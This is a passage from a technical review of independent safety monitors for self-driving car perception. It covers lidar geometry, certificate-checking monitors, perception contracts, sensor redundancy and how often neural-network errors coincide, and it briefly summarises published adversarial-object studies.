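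The speeds in the table are still upper limits, because cars reflect much less light than the test panel. In another chamber study, *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), a car without its number plate registered between 0 and 35 on the lidar's reflectivity scale, which runs to 255.

Fog also reflects light. In *FogDrive*, if this reflection is stronger than the return from a solid object, the simulator replaces the object's return with a nearer point. A geometric detector would then report a false obstacle close to the car and miss the real one behind it. The attenuation formula does not cover this, so the monitor needs a separate way to recognise fog and reduce the speed limit. Bansal and colleagues treat recognising such conditions as a separate problem.

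### Hills and moving objects

Because Depth Clustering follows the road from one return to the next, it handles hills better than a method that projects a flat road ahead. Only a change in gradient between the car and the obstacle affects the calculation, though a sudden change that exceeds the 10-degree threshold can still look like an obstacle. A lower threshold would detect flatter obstacles but would also stop the car at steep driveways and ramps.

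No threshold helps detect an obstacle just beyond the top of a hill, because the road blocks the sensor's beams. The monitor has to keep the vehicle slow enough to stop within the visible stretch of road.

The safety guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away. For an oncoming vehicle, the monitor has to add the distance the vehicle covers while the car stops. At 70 km/h, the car needs about 41 m and 3.7 seconds to stop. A vehicle approaching at the same speed covers another 73 m in that time, so the monitor would have to detect it 114 m away, beyond the lidar's 75 m range. It would also need an estimate of the vehicle's speed, which a single ordinary lidar scan does not provide. Even then, stopping cannot prevent a collision if the other vehicle keeps coming.

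### Removing false detections without removing obstacles

Researchers at Intel have tried to reduce the false detections that spray and low branches cause in a geometric detector, while keeping the monitor simple.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that divides the area around the car into a grid with cells 0.5 m wide. Lidar returns from obstacles raise the probability that a cell is occupied. If an occupied cell lies outside every object the main system reports, the monitor flags a possible missed detection. The check took an average of 18 milliseconds on a low-power Intel Atom processor, which Buerkle and colleagues regard as a candidate for safety-certified hardware.

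The experiments tested errors in the position and speed of detected objects, but not cases where the main system missed an object. With 0.5 m cells, the grid reliably caught errors that placed an object at least 0.7 m too far away. The design assumes that another function has already removed sensor returns from the road surface.

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Perception* that removing those returns safely is not straightforward, and propose a filter for it. The filter moves up each column of the range image and treats a slope of up to 5 degrees as road. It then scores each return by its height above the road. Returns from the road, or from high enough for the car to pass beneath, score 0, and returns that clearly belong to an obstacle score 1.

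The monitor always keeps returns with a score above 0.9. For scores between 0.5 and 0.9, it uses two neural networks, one for lidar and one for camera images. The networks can add uncertain returns to the result but cannot remove any that the rules have accepted. If the networks fail, the monitor therefore performs no worse than the rules alone.

The researchers tested the design on 3,046 relevant objects in the Lyft dataset, up to 36 m ahead of the car. They compared it with PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data and reports those above a chosen confidence threshold.

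| Configuration | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone, clear obstacles only | 15 | 41 |
| Rules alone, uncertain returns included | 4 | 539 |
| Rules with both networks | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars alone, threshold 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
| PointPillars alone, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars at 0.3, corrected by the full monitor | 4 | 85 |

The networks removed most of the false detections that the sensitive rules produced, without adding missed objects. But a safety argument that does not depend on the networks has to use the 15 missed objects in the first row, not the 4 in the third. According to Buerkle and colleagues, the remaining missed objects were heavily occluded, with at least one detected car in front of them.

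PointPillars depended strongly on its threshold. In one scene, raising the threshold by 0.1 made it miss an entire truck directly ahead. The researchers trained PointPillars and the monitor's lidar network on other frames from the test scenes, which probably made the test easier for them. This training did not affect the rules or the camera network, which was already trained. A vehicle can stop from 65 km/h within the tested distance of 36 m, so the results apply to city driving rather than highways.

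The false detections included branches over the road, spray behind another car, and roadside plants that an inaccurate map had placed on the road. Buerkle and colleagues consider spray less serious because it requires a vehicle ahead, and the car would keep only a slightly longer distance. Sudden braking for spray would be more dangerous at highway speed with traffic close behind. About 2 percent of the full monitor's reports were false, but the paper does not give the number of needless interventions per hour or kilometre, which a manufacturer would need to know.

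### Geometry from cameras and radar

Two cameras mounted side by side can also measure distance without recognising objects. A point in the scene appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called disparity, becomes smaller with distance. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, a disparity error of e pixels causes a distance error of about

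ΔD = D²e / (fB)

The distance error of stereo cameras grows with the square of the distance. For cameras 30 cm apart with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, it is about 0.4 m at 30 m and 5.6 m at 116 m. *Perception Simplex* cites this quadratic growth as one reason to use lidar, whose error grows only linearly with distance. Stereo cameras also need visible texture to match the two images, so they can miss a plain white trailer or an unlit car at night. They are therefore more useful at city speeds than as the only independent channel on a highway.

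Imaging radar measures height as well as direction, distance and speed. Explicit rules can detect its echoes, for instance by reporting a cell whose energy is well above that of its neighbours. A radar that can separate echoes 1 degree apart in elevation could distinguish the bridge in the earlier example from the stopped car 2.5 degrees below it. At 116 m, 1 degree corresponds to 2 m, so the same radar could not measure the height of debris. Imaging radar's main advantage is in bad weather. *FogDrive* left its radar data unchanged in all fog conditions, on the grounds that simulated degradation would introduce an artefact, not a real failure.

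### Networks and emergency braking for general obstacles

Some neural networks detect occupied space without classifying what occupies it. The lidar network in *Safe Perception*, for example, divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and estimates whether an object occupies each one. Occupancy networks extend the idea to three dimensions and can work from camera images alone. Tesla presented such a network in 2022.

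These networks can represent an overturned truck or a fallen tree that does not fit any class in an object list, but whether they detect it depends on their training. Buerkle and colleagues trained their network on labelled boxes and treated all other cells as empty, so it learned to ignore unlabelled objects. Training on measured lidar geometry instead of boxes can reduce this problem. But detection is still learned, and nobody can state a minimum obstacle height at which it is guaranteed, whereas the model for Depth Clustering gives such a height.

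Carmakers have begun to use such networks for automatic emergency braking (AEB). Conventional AEB responds mainly to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, while general-obstacle AEB is meant to respond to other solid objects too. Huawei, for example, introduced a driver-assistance system in 2023 that combines lidar, radar and cameras in what it calls a General Obstacle Detection network.

General-obstacle automatic emergency braking (AEB) improves detection of obstacles outside the usual classes, but it gives the monitor an independent view of the road only if the planner does not use the same network. Assessors should therefore ask which networks and training data it shares with the planner, at what speeds it works, and how often it brakes when nothing is in the way.

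### Safety laser scanners in industry

In factories and warehouses, certified machines already detect people and objects without recognising them. A safety laser scanner sweeps a single beam across a horizontal plane, often 10 to 20 cm above the floor. An engineer defines a protective field around a machine or ahead of a vehicle. If the scanner detects an object of at least a specified size in that field, it switches off its safety outputs, which stops the machine or vehicle.

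Part 3 of the international standard IEC 61496 sets requirements for these scanners and fills the same role as a detectability model. The manufacturer must state the smallest object the scanner detects and the maximum size of the protective field, and show by testing that the scanner meets both for very dark and highly reflective surfaces. The scanner also checks itself for internal faults and for dirt on its window. The same device may measure distances of several tens of metres, but protective fields typically extend only about 4 to 9 m, the range within which detection is reliable enough for a safety function.

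Such a short range is enough at low speed. A warehouse vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² after a response time of 0.2 seconds can stop within 5 m from almost 11 km/h, with no allowance for measurement error. An unnecessary stop is also much less dangerous than on a highway, because no fast traffic is following.

The flat floor removes the most difficult step in Depth Clustering, which is separating obstacles from the ground. As long as the scan plane stays above the floor, every solid surface it meets inside the protective field is an obstacle. If a scanner mounted 20 cm high tilts forward by 1 degree, its beam reaches the floor after about 11 m, beyond the protective field. A car with a scanner at the same height would have to hold its tilt below 0.1 degrees to keep the beam off the road for 116 m, which is impossible when it brakes or crosses a bump.

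A single plane also misses objects entirely above or below it, such as a table top or the raised forks of another vehicle. On a controlled site, the operator can keep such objects off the route or add sensors at other heights. A road vehicle needs many beams to cover the range of possible obstacles, and some of those beams will always hit the road.

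## Checking the output of perception instead of repeating it

A geometric detector finds objects on the road independently of the main perception system. Other monitors check that system's output, which takes less computation and gives them more detail than simple rules could extract. But to catch a stopped car that perception missed, such a monitor must also use data that the car has affected, such as raw lidar points or another sensor's output.

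### Evidence that the road is clear

Most monitors let a car continue unless they find a reason to stop it, so when perception misses an object, the car keeps going. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) reverses this rule. Its monitor lets the car continue only if the main system supplies evidence that the way ahead is clear. The main system sends this evidence in a certificate containing the proposed action and selected sensor readings that support it. It can use any software to choose the readings, including neural networks. The monitor only has to check them, just as the verified component in Sha's sorting program only had to check the order of the list.

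Jackson and colleagues chose this design because they doubt that a monitor with its own simple perception can be small enough to verify, prevent most collisions and still avoid needless braking. The geometric detectors described above weaken that argument in clear weather, but they still report false obstacles in snow and spray.

A lidar pulse that reflects off something 150 m away has crossed 150 m of empty space. If many such points lie close together, nothing larger than the gaps between them can be standing in the way. The certificate for driving straight ahead contains rows of these points, and the monitor checks three properties:

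- **Distance.** Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread.** The points extend across the whole lane and from the road up to the height of a vehicle.
- **Density.** Neighbouring points are no farther apart than a fixed limit. The monitor first projects all points onto an upright plane at the stopping distance, so that it can compare them.

For one row with points at positions x₀ to xₙ and a permitted gap of δ, the spread and density checks require

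|x₀ − left| ≤ δ, |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ| ≤ δ, |xₙ − right| ≤ δ

where left and right are the lane edges. Any stretch of the row longer than δ then contains at least one point. An obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one beam, so that beam's point would be too close. If the main system has missed a stopped car, its certificate either includes points on the car, which fail the distance check, or omits them and leaves a gap. The monitor rejects it in both cases.

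The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the main system filtered out the points on the confetti. The remaining points were dense enough, so the monitor accepted the certificate. They then changed the filter to also remove plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left gaps that were too wide, so the monitor rejected the certificate.

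The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the researchers proved by hand that it meets its specification. They compare its length with the 2,162 lines in the main system's part, but all except 98 of those lines belong to general-purpose libraries, which makes the ratio weaker evidence than the proof.

### Where certificates fail

A certificate rules out only obstacles above a certain size. In an earlier paper, also titled *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues give a setting that rules out obstacles 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or 90 cm wide at 96 m. At 96 m, this setting would detect a car but not a motorcycle. A horizontal barrier arm can fit between two rows of beams and be missed. As with geometric detection, the monitor also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock.

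Besides the lidar points, the published code takes the stopping distance, lane edges and permitted gaps as inputs. A production monitor would need to get these values from a verified source, because a faulty main system could otherwise pass the check by supplying a gap limit of several metres. To protect the points as well, Jackson and colleagues propose that the lidar sign each one cryptographically so that the main system cannot alter or invent any. The model car did not sign its points, but in a timing test, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds.

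An open highway is harder to check because the lidar beams may hit nothing. If the lidar is 2 m above a flat road, a beam that is 1 m above the surface at 116 m does not reach the road until 232 m, which is beyond the range of many sensors. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, states that the absence of readings should never count as evidence. Yet its density check represents the sky and anything out of range as points at infinite distance, so a dark car that reflects too little light would produce the same result as an empty road.

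To avoid this, a designer could require real returns only up to about 0.8 m above the road. Beams that are below that height at 116 m hit the road within 200 m, although the road may reflect too little light back at such a shallow angle. This height limit would still cover the back of a stopped car, but not the side of a high trailer like the one in Delray Beach.

Guajardo and colleagues also check that the points assigned to one object lie close together and move at similar velocities, so that the main system cannot merge a pedestrian with a nearby car. In a simulation modelled on the Tempe crash, their monitor would have braked because a crossing bicycle was too close for the car's speed. But the checks can fail for a surface almost edge-on to the lidar, and they don't allow for sensor noise or single missing points. Since every rejected certificate triggers an intervention, such failures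 would cause needless braking.

Chow and colleagues designed another certificate for lane lines. It contains the camera image and the proposed lines, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and aligned with bright edges in the image. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It also rejected correct lines when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. A version with lidar detected a false lane line above the road surface, but the monitor had to rely on the main system's estimate of where the ground was.

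The approach is still used for planning. *Planning to Stop* (2026) applies the same separation of proposal and check to robot motion, and its guarantee holds only if the controller carries out the certified plan.

### Correcting perception with learned error bounds

A perception contract specifies how far perception may deviate from the truth without making the vehicle unsafe. For each true state x, such as a given distance to the vehicle ahead, the contract defines a set M(x) of permitted observations. Perception's output must always fall within M(x), and the vehicle must stay safe whichever observation in that set the controller acts on.

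Since the car has only the observation y, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, from September 2026, reverses the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The method selects the riskiest of all the true states that could have produced the observation, and the controller acts as if that state were real. Suppose perception reports a vehicle 60 m ahead in fog, and reports of 60 m can come from true distances between 48 and 63 m. The controller would then act as if the vehicle were 48 m away.

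The researchers learned the set from about 5,000 pairs of true states and observations, collected in three hours of simulated driving. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Running the network repeatedly on the same observation gives a range of possible states.

The tests used the CARLA simulator and covered 54 combinations of road layout, weather and controller. A run counted as unsafe if the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. With exact information from the simulator, all 54 runs were safe. With learned detectors for vehicles and lanes, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these runs took on average 2.8 percent longer than with exact information.

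In the 12 remaining runs, the true state was sometimes outside the set the network inferred. Even the riskiest state in the set could then be less dangerous than the real one. The safety proof assumes that the set always contains the true state, but in separate test data it did so only 91.2 percent of the time. If such errors were independent, the set would contain the true state for ten observations in a row only about 40 percent of the time. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller and none involved the simplest one, so the outcome also depended on how the controller handled the errors.

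The method corrects a distance that perception has reported, so it can't correct for a vehicle that perception misses. In one of the paper's illustrations, the detector fails to find a vehicle in bad weather. A contract that also treated "no vehicle" as an observation would have to allow for a stopped vehicle directly ahead, so it would never let the car move. A safety margin for unreported vehicles would have the same effect.

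### Consistency with known geometry

A camera-based landing system can check its output against the positions of a runway's four corners, which are in a published database. A neural network finds the corners in the camera image, and software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The four corners provide eight measurements, and the calculation has only six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, so the two extra measurements make the check possible.

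The software finds the position and orientation x̂ that best fit the measured corners zᵢ. It then calculates where the known corners cᵢ should appear in the image, p(cᵢ, x̂), and accepts the result only if the total mismatch is small:

Σ ‖zᵢ − p(cᵢ, x̂)‖² ≤ T

The threshold T depends on the normal measurement error. Satellite navigation receivers in aircraft have long used the same principle. They need four satellites to calculate position and time, and use a fifth to check whether the measurements agree.

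Suppose an aircraft is 3,000 m from a runway that is 45 m wide and 3,000 m long, and the network mistakenly marks the corners of a parallel taxiway of the same length but only 23 m wide. The near end looks as narrow as the runway would from 5,870 m, and the far end as narrow as it would from 11,740 m. If these were the runway's corners, the runway would be 5,870 m long, almost twice its published length, so they fail the check.

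If the network finds no runway, the software has no corners to work with and the aircraft can abandon the approach. The check can reveal a missed runway because the database shows that one should be there. But it cannot reveal a vehicle parked on the runway, and it would accept a parallel runway of the same size. A similar check in a car would miss temporary obstacles, since no database lists cars that have just broken down.

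### Consistency over time and between sensors

A monitor can check whether perception's reports are consistent over time, because solid objects do not vanish from one moment to the next. If a stationary object is 80 m ahead and the car is travelling at 33.5 m/s, the object should be about 77 m ahead a tenth of a second later. The monitor can raise an alarm if the object disappears from perception's list without leaving the field of view or passing behind something else. This would help when a tracker drops an object, as the Uber software dropped the pedestrian's earlier positions in Tempe. It would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the system had no earlier report of the stopped car to compare against.

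Other monitors check perception's reports against common sense, for example by rejecting a report of a mailbox crossing the street. Guajardo and colleagues point out that these monitors do not detect objects that perception has dropped from the scene.

Comparing two sensors can reveal an object that one of them missed. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the object lists of a camera network and a lidar network. The monitor checks only objects in a safe zone around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It raises a safety flag if the lists differ by more than a set tolerance in an object's class, distance or dimensions.

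The researchers tested this in a car park using a Volkswagen ID.3 and a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network did not assign it to any vehicle class. The monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. It would not have done so if both networks had missed the box.

The proposed architecture also has a voter, which excludes any network whose output deviates too much from the others. If one of three networks detects a stopped car and the other two miss it, the voter could exclude the only correct network. The monitor would still raise a flag, but the self-driving car would have to act on it even though the stopped car no longer appears in the combined output.

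### Unfamiliar scenes and low confidence

Another kind of monitor estimates whether perception is likely to be wrong, without identifying the error. It may examine the sensor data, the neural network's internal activity or the network's confidence in its answers. Some monitors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it learned to do this on the training images, a poor reconstruction suggests that the new image is unlike them.

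Aslam and colleagues use this kind of detector in their anomaly monitor. In a second car park test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The monitor flagged the scene as unfamiliar, and the car made an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the perception network on the recorded data, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer flagged the scene. Both phases used the same scene, so the result does not show that the network would recognise people lying elsewhere.

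Both tests were qualitative, and the researchers ran each monitor separately. They did not test the planned switch to a conventional, geometry-based detector when the anomaly monitor raises a flag.

Such a monitor analyzes the image itself, so it can respond to an object that is missing from the object list. But a missed object need not look unusual. The Honda in San Antonio, for example, was an ordinary car on a lit road. In a 1920 by 1080 image from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a car 116 m away would cover about 26 by 22 pixels, or less than 0.03 percent of the image, so an anomaly score for the whole image would barely change. A map of local anomalies could help, but only if the monitor rates the car as unusual.

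In their survey of such monitors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues also warn that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data can be dangerous. They found conflicting results in the literature and no firm basis for ranking the methods. In one comparison, several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

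Confidence scores are also often high when the network is wrong, and a detector scores only the objects it reports, so a car it misses completely has no score. A common alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with different parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. If every run misses the car, the answers agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

Most of these monitors are learned themselves, which raises the original problem again. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) expresses the learned part as human-readable rules, which makes it easier to inspect. The classifier behind the rules is still often less than 100 percent accurate.

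### Planning around a missed object

Once a monitor suspects that perception has missed something, the car has to determine whether the error matters. A missed parked car on a side street may not affect the planned path. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, train a neural network called SPARQ to make this judgement and select a safer plan if necessary. It replaces the slower calculations of *Task-Aware Risk Estimation*, an earlier method that compared a plan's risk in the perceived scene with its risk in a plausible alternative.

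The researchers created training data from recorded traffic scenes in Las Vegas, usually deleting one road user from each. A planner proposed paths through the incomplete scene, and a rule-based program scored them in the complete one. SPARQ learned to predict these scores from the incomplete scene, the proposed path, and the position and speed of the missing road user. It can assess about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds. In one example, where a car ahead had been missed, it chose a lane change to the left because another vehicle blocked the lane on the right.

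For the most dangerous class of plans, the researchers compared SPARQ with a method that calculates everywhere the missed road user could go and rejects any path through that area.

| Method | Dangerous plans it recognised | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Every reachable position, with varying speed | 99% | 30% |

SPARQ gave far fewer false warnings than the more cautious method, but it missed 8 percent of the dangerous plans, while the other method missed 1 percent. The comparison somewhat favoured SPARQ, because the program that produced the correct answers used the same model of vehicle motion as SPARQ's training data.

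SPARQ cannot detect the missed car. Another monitor must supply the car's estimated position and speed, and in these tests the researchers provided the exact values. The network can also map every position in a scene where a missed road user would make the plan dangerous. An engineer could use this map to decide where to check most carefully with an independent detector.

### Which checks are simple enough

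A check is a good candidate for a high integrity level if engineers can state exactly what it should do, verify all of its code and trace its inputs to trusted sources. Learned monitors do not meet the first condition, however well they perform in tests. The table applies these criteria and also shows whether each check can reveal an object that the main perception system never reported.

| Check | Can it reveal an unreported object? | Simple enough for a high integrity level? |
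|---|---|---|
| Lidar certificate | Yes, if the object is larger than the permitted gaps and an absent return does not count as clear road | Yes, with signed points and limits from a verified source |
| Runway geometry | It can reveal a missed runway, but not an obstacle on it | Yes, with a verified database and camera calibration |
| Consistency over time | Only if perception reported the object earlier | Yes, if the rules are fixed |
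| Comparison of two object lists | Only if the other network reported it | The comparison is, but the networks are not |
| Perception contract | No | No, if the error bounds are learned |
| Detector of unfamiliar input | Sometimes, if the object looks unusual | Generally no, because most are learned |
| SPARQ | No, another monitor must locate the object | No |

For a stopped car on a highway, only the lidar certificate meets both requirements. Its weakness is low availability, because the car must slow down or stop whenever the main system cannot produce enough evidence, even if the road is empty.

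## Adding other sensors or a separately trained network

Comparing two object lists can reveal a missed car only if one of the lists contains it. Engineers can get a second list by training another network on the same camera images, or by adding a lidar or radar with its own network. Early fusion instead feeds the data from all the sensors into one network. This network often detects more objects than one using a single sensor would, but it produces only one list, so a monitor has nothing to compare it with.

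### What early fusion gives up

A fused network can depend heavily on one of its sensors. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a camera-lidar detector whose developers sometimes withheld a sensor during training so that the network would learn to work without that sensor. The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which rises as a detector misses fewer objects and reports fewer false ones. The MambaFusion detector kept 85.2 percent of its normal mAP without cameras, but only 67.3 percent without lidar.

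Other designs have no such fallback. *CrossRay3D* (2025) reports that an older detector, TransFusion, fails when lidar data is absent. TransFusion uses lidar to propose where objects might be and treats images only as an aid, according to *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025). TransFusion could therefore miss a dark car that returns too few laser pulses, even if the camera has a clear view of it.

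Fusion also lets a fault in one sensor's data corrupt the combined result. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid a car from a fused detector by adding a limited number of false lidar points above it, without changing the camera images. A separate camera network would have processed those images unaffected by the false points.

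### Causes that two channels still share

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, because the number of sensors is a poor measure of it. The table applies this to four pairs of channels. Each cell lists the channels that a given cause can prevent from reporting an obstacle. In the first three pairs, each sensor has its own network.

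| Cause | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Two camera networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Both | Camera | Lidar | Both |
| Spray or heavy snow | Both | Camera, sometimes radar | Lidar, sometimes radar | Both |
| Darkness | Camera | Camera | Neither | Both |
| Low sun | Camera, sometimes lidar | Camera | Sometimes lidar | Both |
| Occlusion | Both | Usually both | Usually both | Both |
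| Dirt | Both, if it covers both windows | Camera; thick slush also blocks radar | Lidar; thick slush also blocks radar | Both, if they use one camera |
| Mounting or calibration | Both, if they share a bracket or reference | Both, if they share a bracket or reference | Both, if they share a bracket or reference | Both, if they use one camera |
| Shared labels or pretrained backbone | Both, mainly through labels | Both, mainly through labels | Both, mainly through labels | Both, through either |
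| Objects rare in everyone's data | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Deliberate attack | Both | Both | Both | Both |

Radar has a small advantage when one vehicle hides another, because some echoes travel beneath the nearer vehicle. Engineers cannot count on such an echo for every obstacle.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a calibration fault shifts measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy, and that giving more weight to the better sensor does not correct the shift. If a knock bends a bracket that carries both a camera and a lidar, both channels may place a stopped car in the next lane. Comparing them would raise no alarm because they would agree. The paper also lists software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, that corrupt data before fusion.

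Channels that share no hardware can still make the same errors if their networks are trained on the same labels. Annotators often draw boxes around objects in lidar data, as they did for the Waymo recordings described earlier, and developers can use the same boxes to train a camera network. If an object returned no laser pulses, it may have no box, and training then teaches the camera network to treat it as background. A decision not to label certain objects, such as pallets, can also affect both networks.

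A second channel that uses geometric detection is not trained, so it avoids the causes of shared failure listed in the rows for labels and rare objects. Physical causes can still make both channels fail. Adding a lidar network instead brings back some of the dependence that the new sensor was supposed to remove, because the network is trained.

### How often networks err on the same inputs

Engineers studied this kind of dependence in ordinary software long before learned perception. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the results. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes the first large experiment on this method, which Knight and Leveson ran in 1986. The programs contained very few faults, but some of the same errors appeared in more than one version.

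Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, ran a similar test on neural networks that classified handwritten characters and small photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and the initial weights. Even between the most diverse networks, the correlation of errors stayed close to 0.60, where 1 means both networks fail on exactly the same inputs. If each network is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, a correlation of 0.60 means both are wrong on about 0.6 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if their errors were independent.

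They also trained groups of networks with a penalty for making the same errors. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit, as a toy version of different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently. The errors still overlapped too much to allow the large savings in test data that independent channels would. These were small academic tasks, so the exact values do not carry over to cars.

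Vision researchers often use a related measure, error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. As *LAION-C* (2025) explains, it compares how often two classifiers are right or wrong together with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two networks are each right on 90 percent of images. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 93 percent, κ is 0.11 / 0.18, or about 0.61, and each network shares 65 percent of its errors with the other. *LAION-C* found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for recent models compared with people. These lower values give some support for keeping a human driver as another channel, provided the driver is watching the road.

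For object detection in driving, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used 2,000 images per camera from the CARLA simulator. They varied either the detector or the camera position. For each combination they calculated coverage, the average share of objects that at least one version handled correctly, and certainty, the average share that every version handled correctly. For two versions, these figures also give the overlap of errors:

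both wrong = 1 − coverage

average error rate = ((1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty)) / 2

The table applies these formulas to four pairs. The last column divides the second by the first. YOLO is a family of fast image detectors, and RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD are detectors with other architectures.

| Pair | Average error rate | Both wrong | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, cameras 30 cm apart | 19.4% | 15.5% | 80% |
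| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | 9.6% | 52% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 36% |

If the errors were independent, both versions would be wrong on less than 4 percent of objects in each row. Using a newer detector from the same family helped only slightly more than moving the camera by 30 cm. A different architecture helped considerably more, but even FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest coverage of the 21 tested, were both wrong on the same object about twice as often as expected by chance.

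These rates include more than the obstacles that both networks missed. A box in roughly the right place counts as an error if it overlaps the true box too little, although it might be good enough for a monitor. False detections also count as errors, and when only one network reports a phantom object, the other is scored as correct. For missed obstacles alone, the networks' errors could overlap more than the table shows.

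Much larger models repeat their errors too. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested vision-language models and found that, when clicking on items on a computer screen, a second call to the same model repeated 64 to 83 percent of the first call's errors. Using a different model as the check reduced undetected errors by at most 1.5 percentage points at the same acceptance rate. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examined wrong answers on one group of images and then altered the images. A model kept the same wrong answer in 61 percent of cases if at least three quarters of the other model families had also given it, and in 27 percent if at most a quarter had. This suggests that, in a car, the errors two networks share may also be the ones that persist from frame to frame.

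Neither experiment used road scenes or obstacle detectors, but they make it harder to argue that better or larger networks will become independent without deliberate effort.

### Bad weather with several sensors

Radar is the obvious sensor to add to a camera or lidar in fog. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review, ranks radar that also measures height above cameras and lidar in rain, snow, sleet, fog and smoke. Some benchmarks build in this advantage. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) added simulated weather to its camera and lidar data but left the radar data unchanged, citing studies that found fog and rain have negligible effects on radar. Such a test cannot show when radar fails together with the other sensors.

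Results on real recordings are less clear-cut. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested how well fused detectors locate cars up to 72 m ahead in K-Radar, a dataset of drives recorded with a camera, lidar and radar. A lidar-radar detector called L4DR scored 76.8 out of 100 in normal weather, 59.3 in sleet and 53.8 in heavy snow. Park and colleagues point out that both sensors get fewer returns in severe weather, sometimes only a few points on a car.

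The same detector scored 89.7 in fog, higher than in normal conditions, so weather does not explain all of the difference. The foggy drives probably contained easier scenes. All the scores also come from fused networks, so they cannot show how often lidar and radar missed the same car. To measure that, researchers would have to run separate lidar and radar detectors on the same recordings and publish the results for each object.

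### Objects built to defeat several sensors

An attacker can look for a shape that makes networks on different sensors fail together. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a method that adjusts an object's surface to change both its camera image and its lidar returns. The researchers tested three types of object, each in 100 real driving scenes from the KITTI dataset. Detectors that fused camera and lidar data missed the altered objects in more than 91 percent of cases.

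The team then 3D-printed the objects. A car-mounted lidar recorded 108 frames of one, and the detector missed it in 107. In a miniature scene with 20 randomly chosen positions, the object went undetected by both camera and lidar 85 to 90 percent of the time. The trial was small, and the team had access to the open-source driving software it attacked, but the result shows that a single physical cause can make detection fail on two kinds of sensor.

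Geometric detection could offer some protection here, because an odd surface that confuses a network may still return laser pulses, and a rule that flags anything solid above the road may detect it. An object that suppresses the returns is harder to detect. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes one designed against all three sensors, with smooth metal to deflect radar, a coloured patch for the camera and reflective properties that interfere with lidar. It could also defeat a geometric detector, which needs every beam to produce a measurable return.

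Such attacks are probably a much smaller danger on the road than ordinary breakdowns and bad weather. They matter to an assessor mainly because they show which assumptions about independence are false.

### Mobileye's two complete channels

Mobileye bases its automated-vehicle design on separate sensor channels. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars the company built, one that drives with cameras alone and another that drives with radar and lidar alone. The production vehicle combines the two channels, using cameras as the base and adding radar and lidar for safety. Each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, each model passes separately through the company's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules.

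The best argument for this design is that it forces engineers to correct weaknesses that a fused system can hide. In a fused system, good lidar data can make up for a camera network that is poor at detecting, say, trailers. The weakness shows when the car has to drive on cameras alone. A car with separate systems can also keep driving after a sensor fails. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says a vehicle with a fused system would have to stop driving immediately after such a failure, although the *MambaFusion* results suggest that some fused detectors would keep part of their ability.

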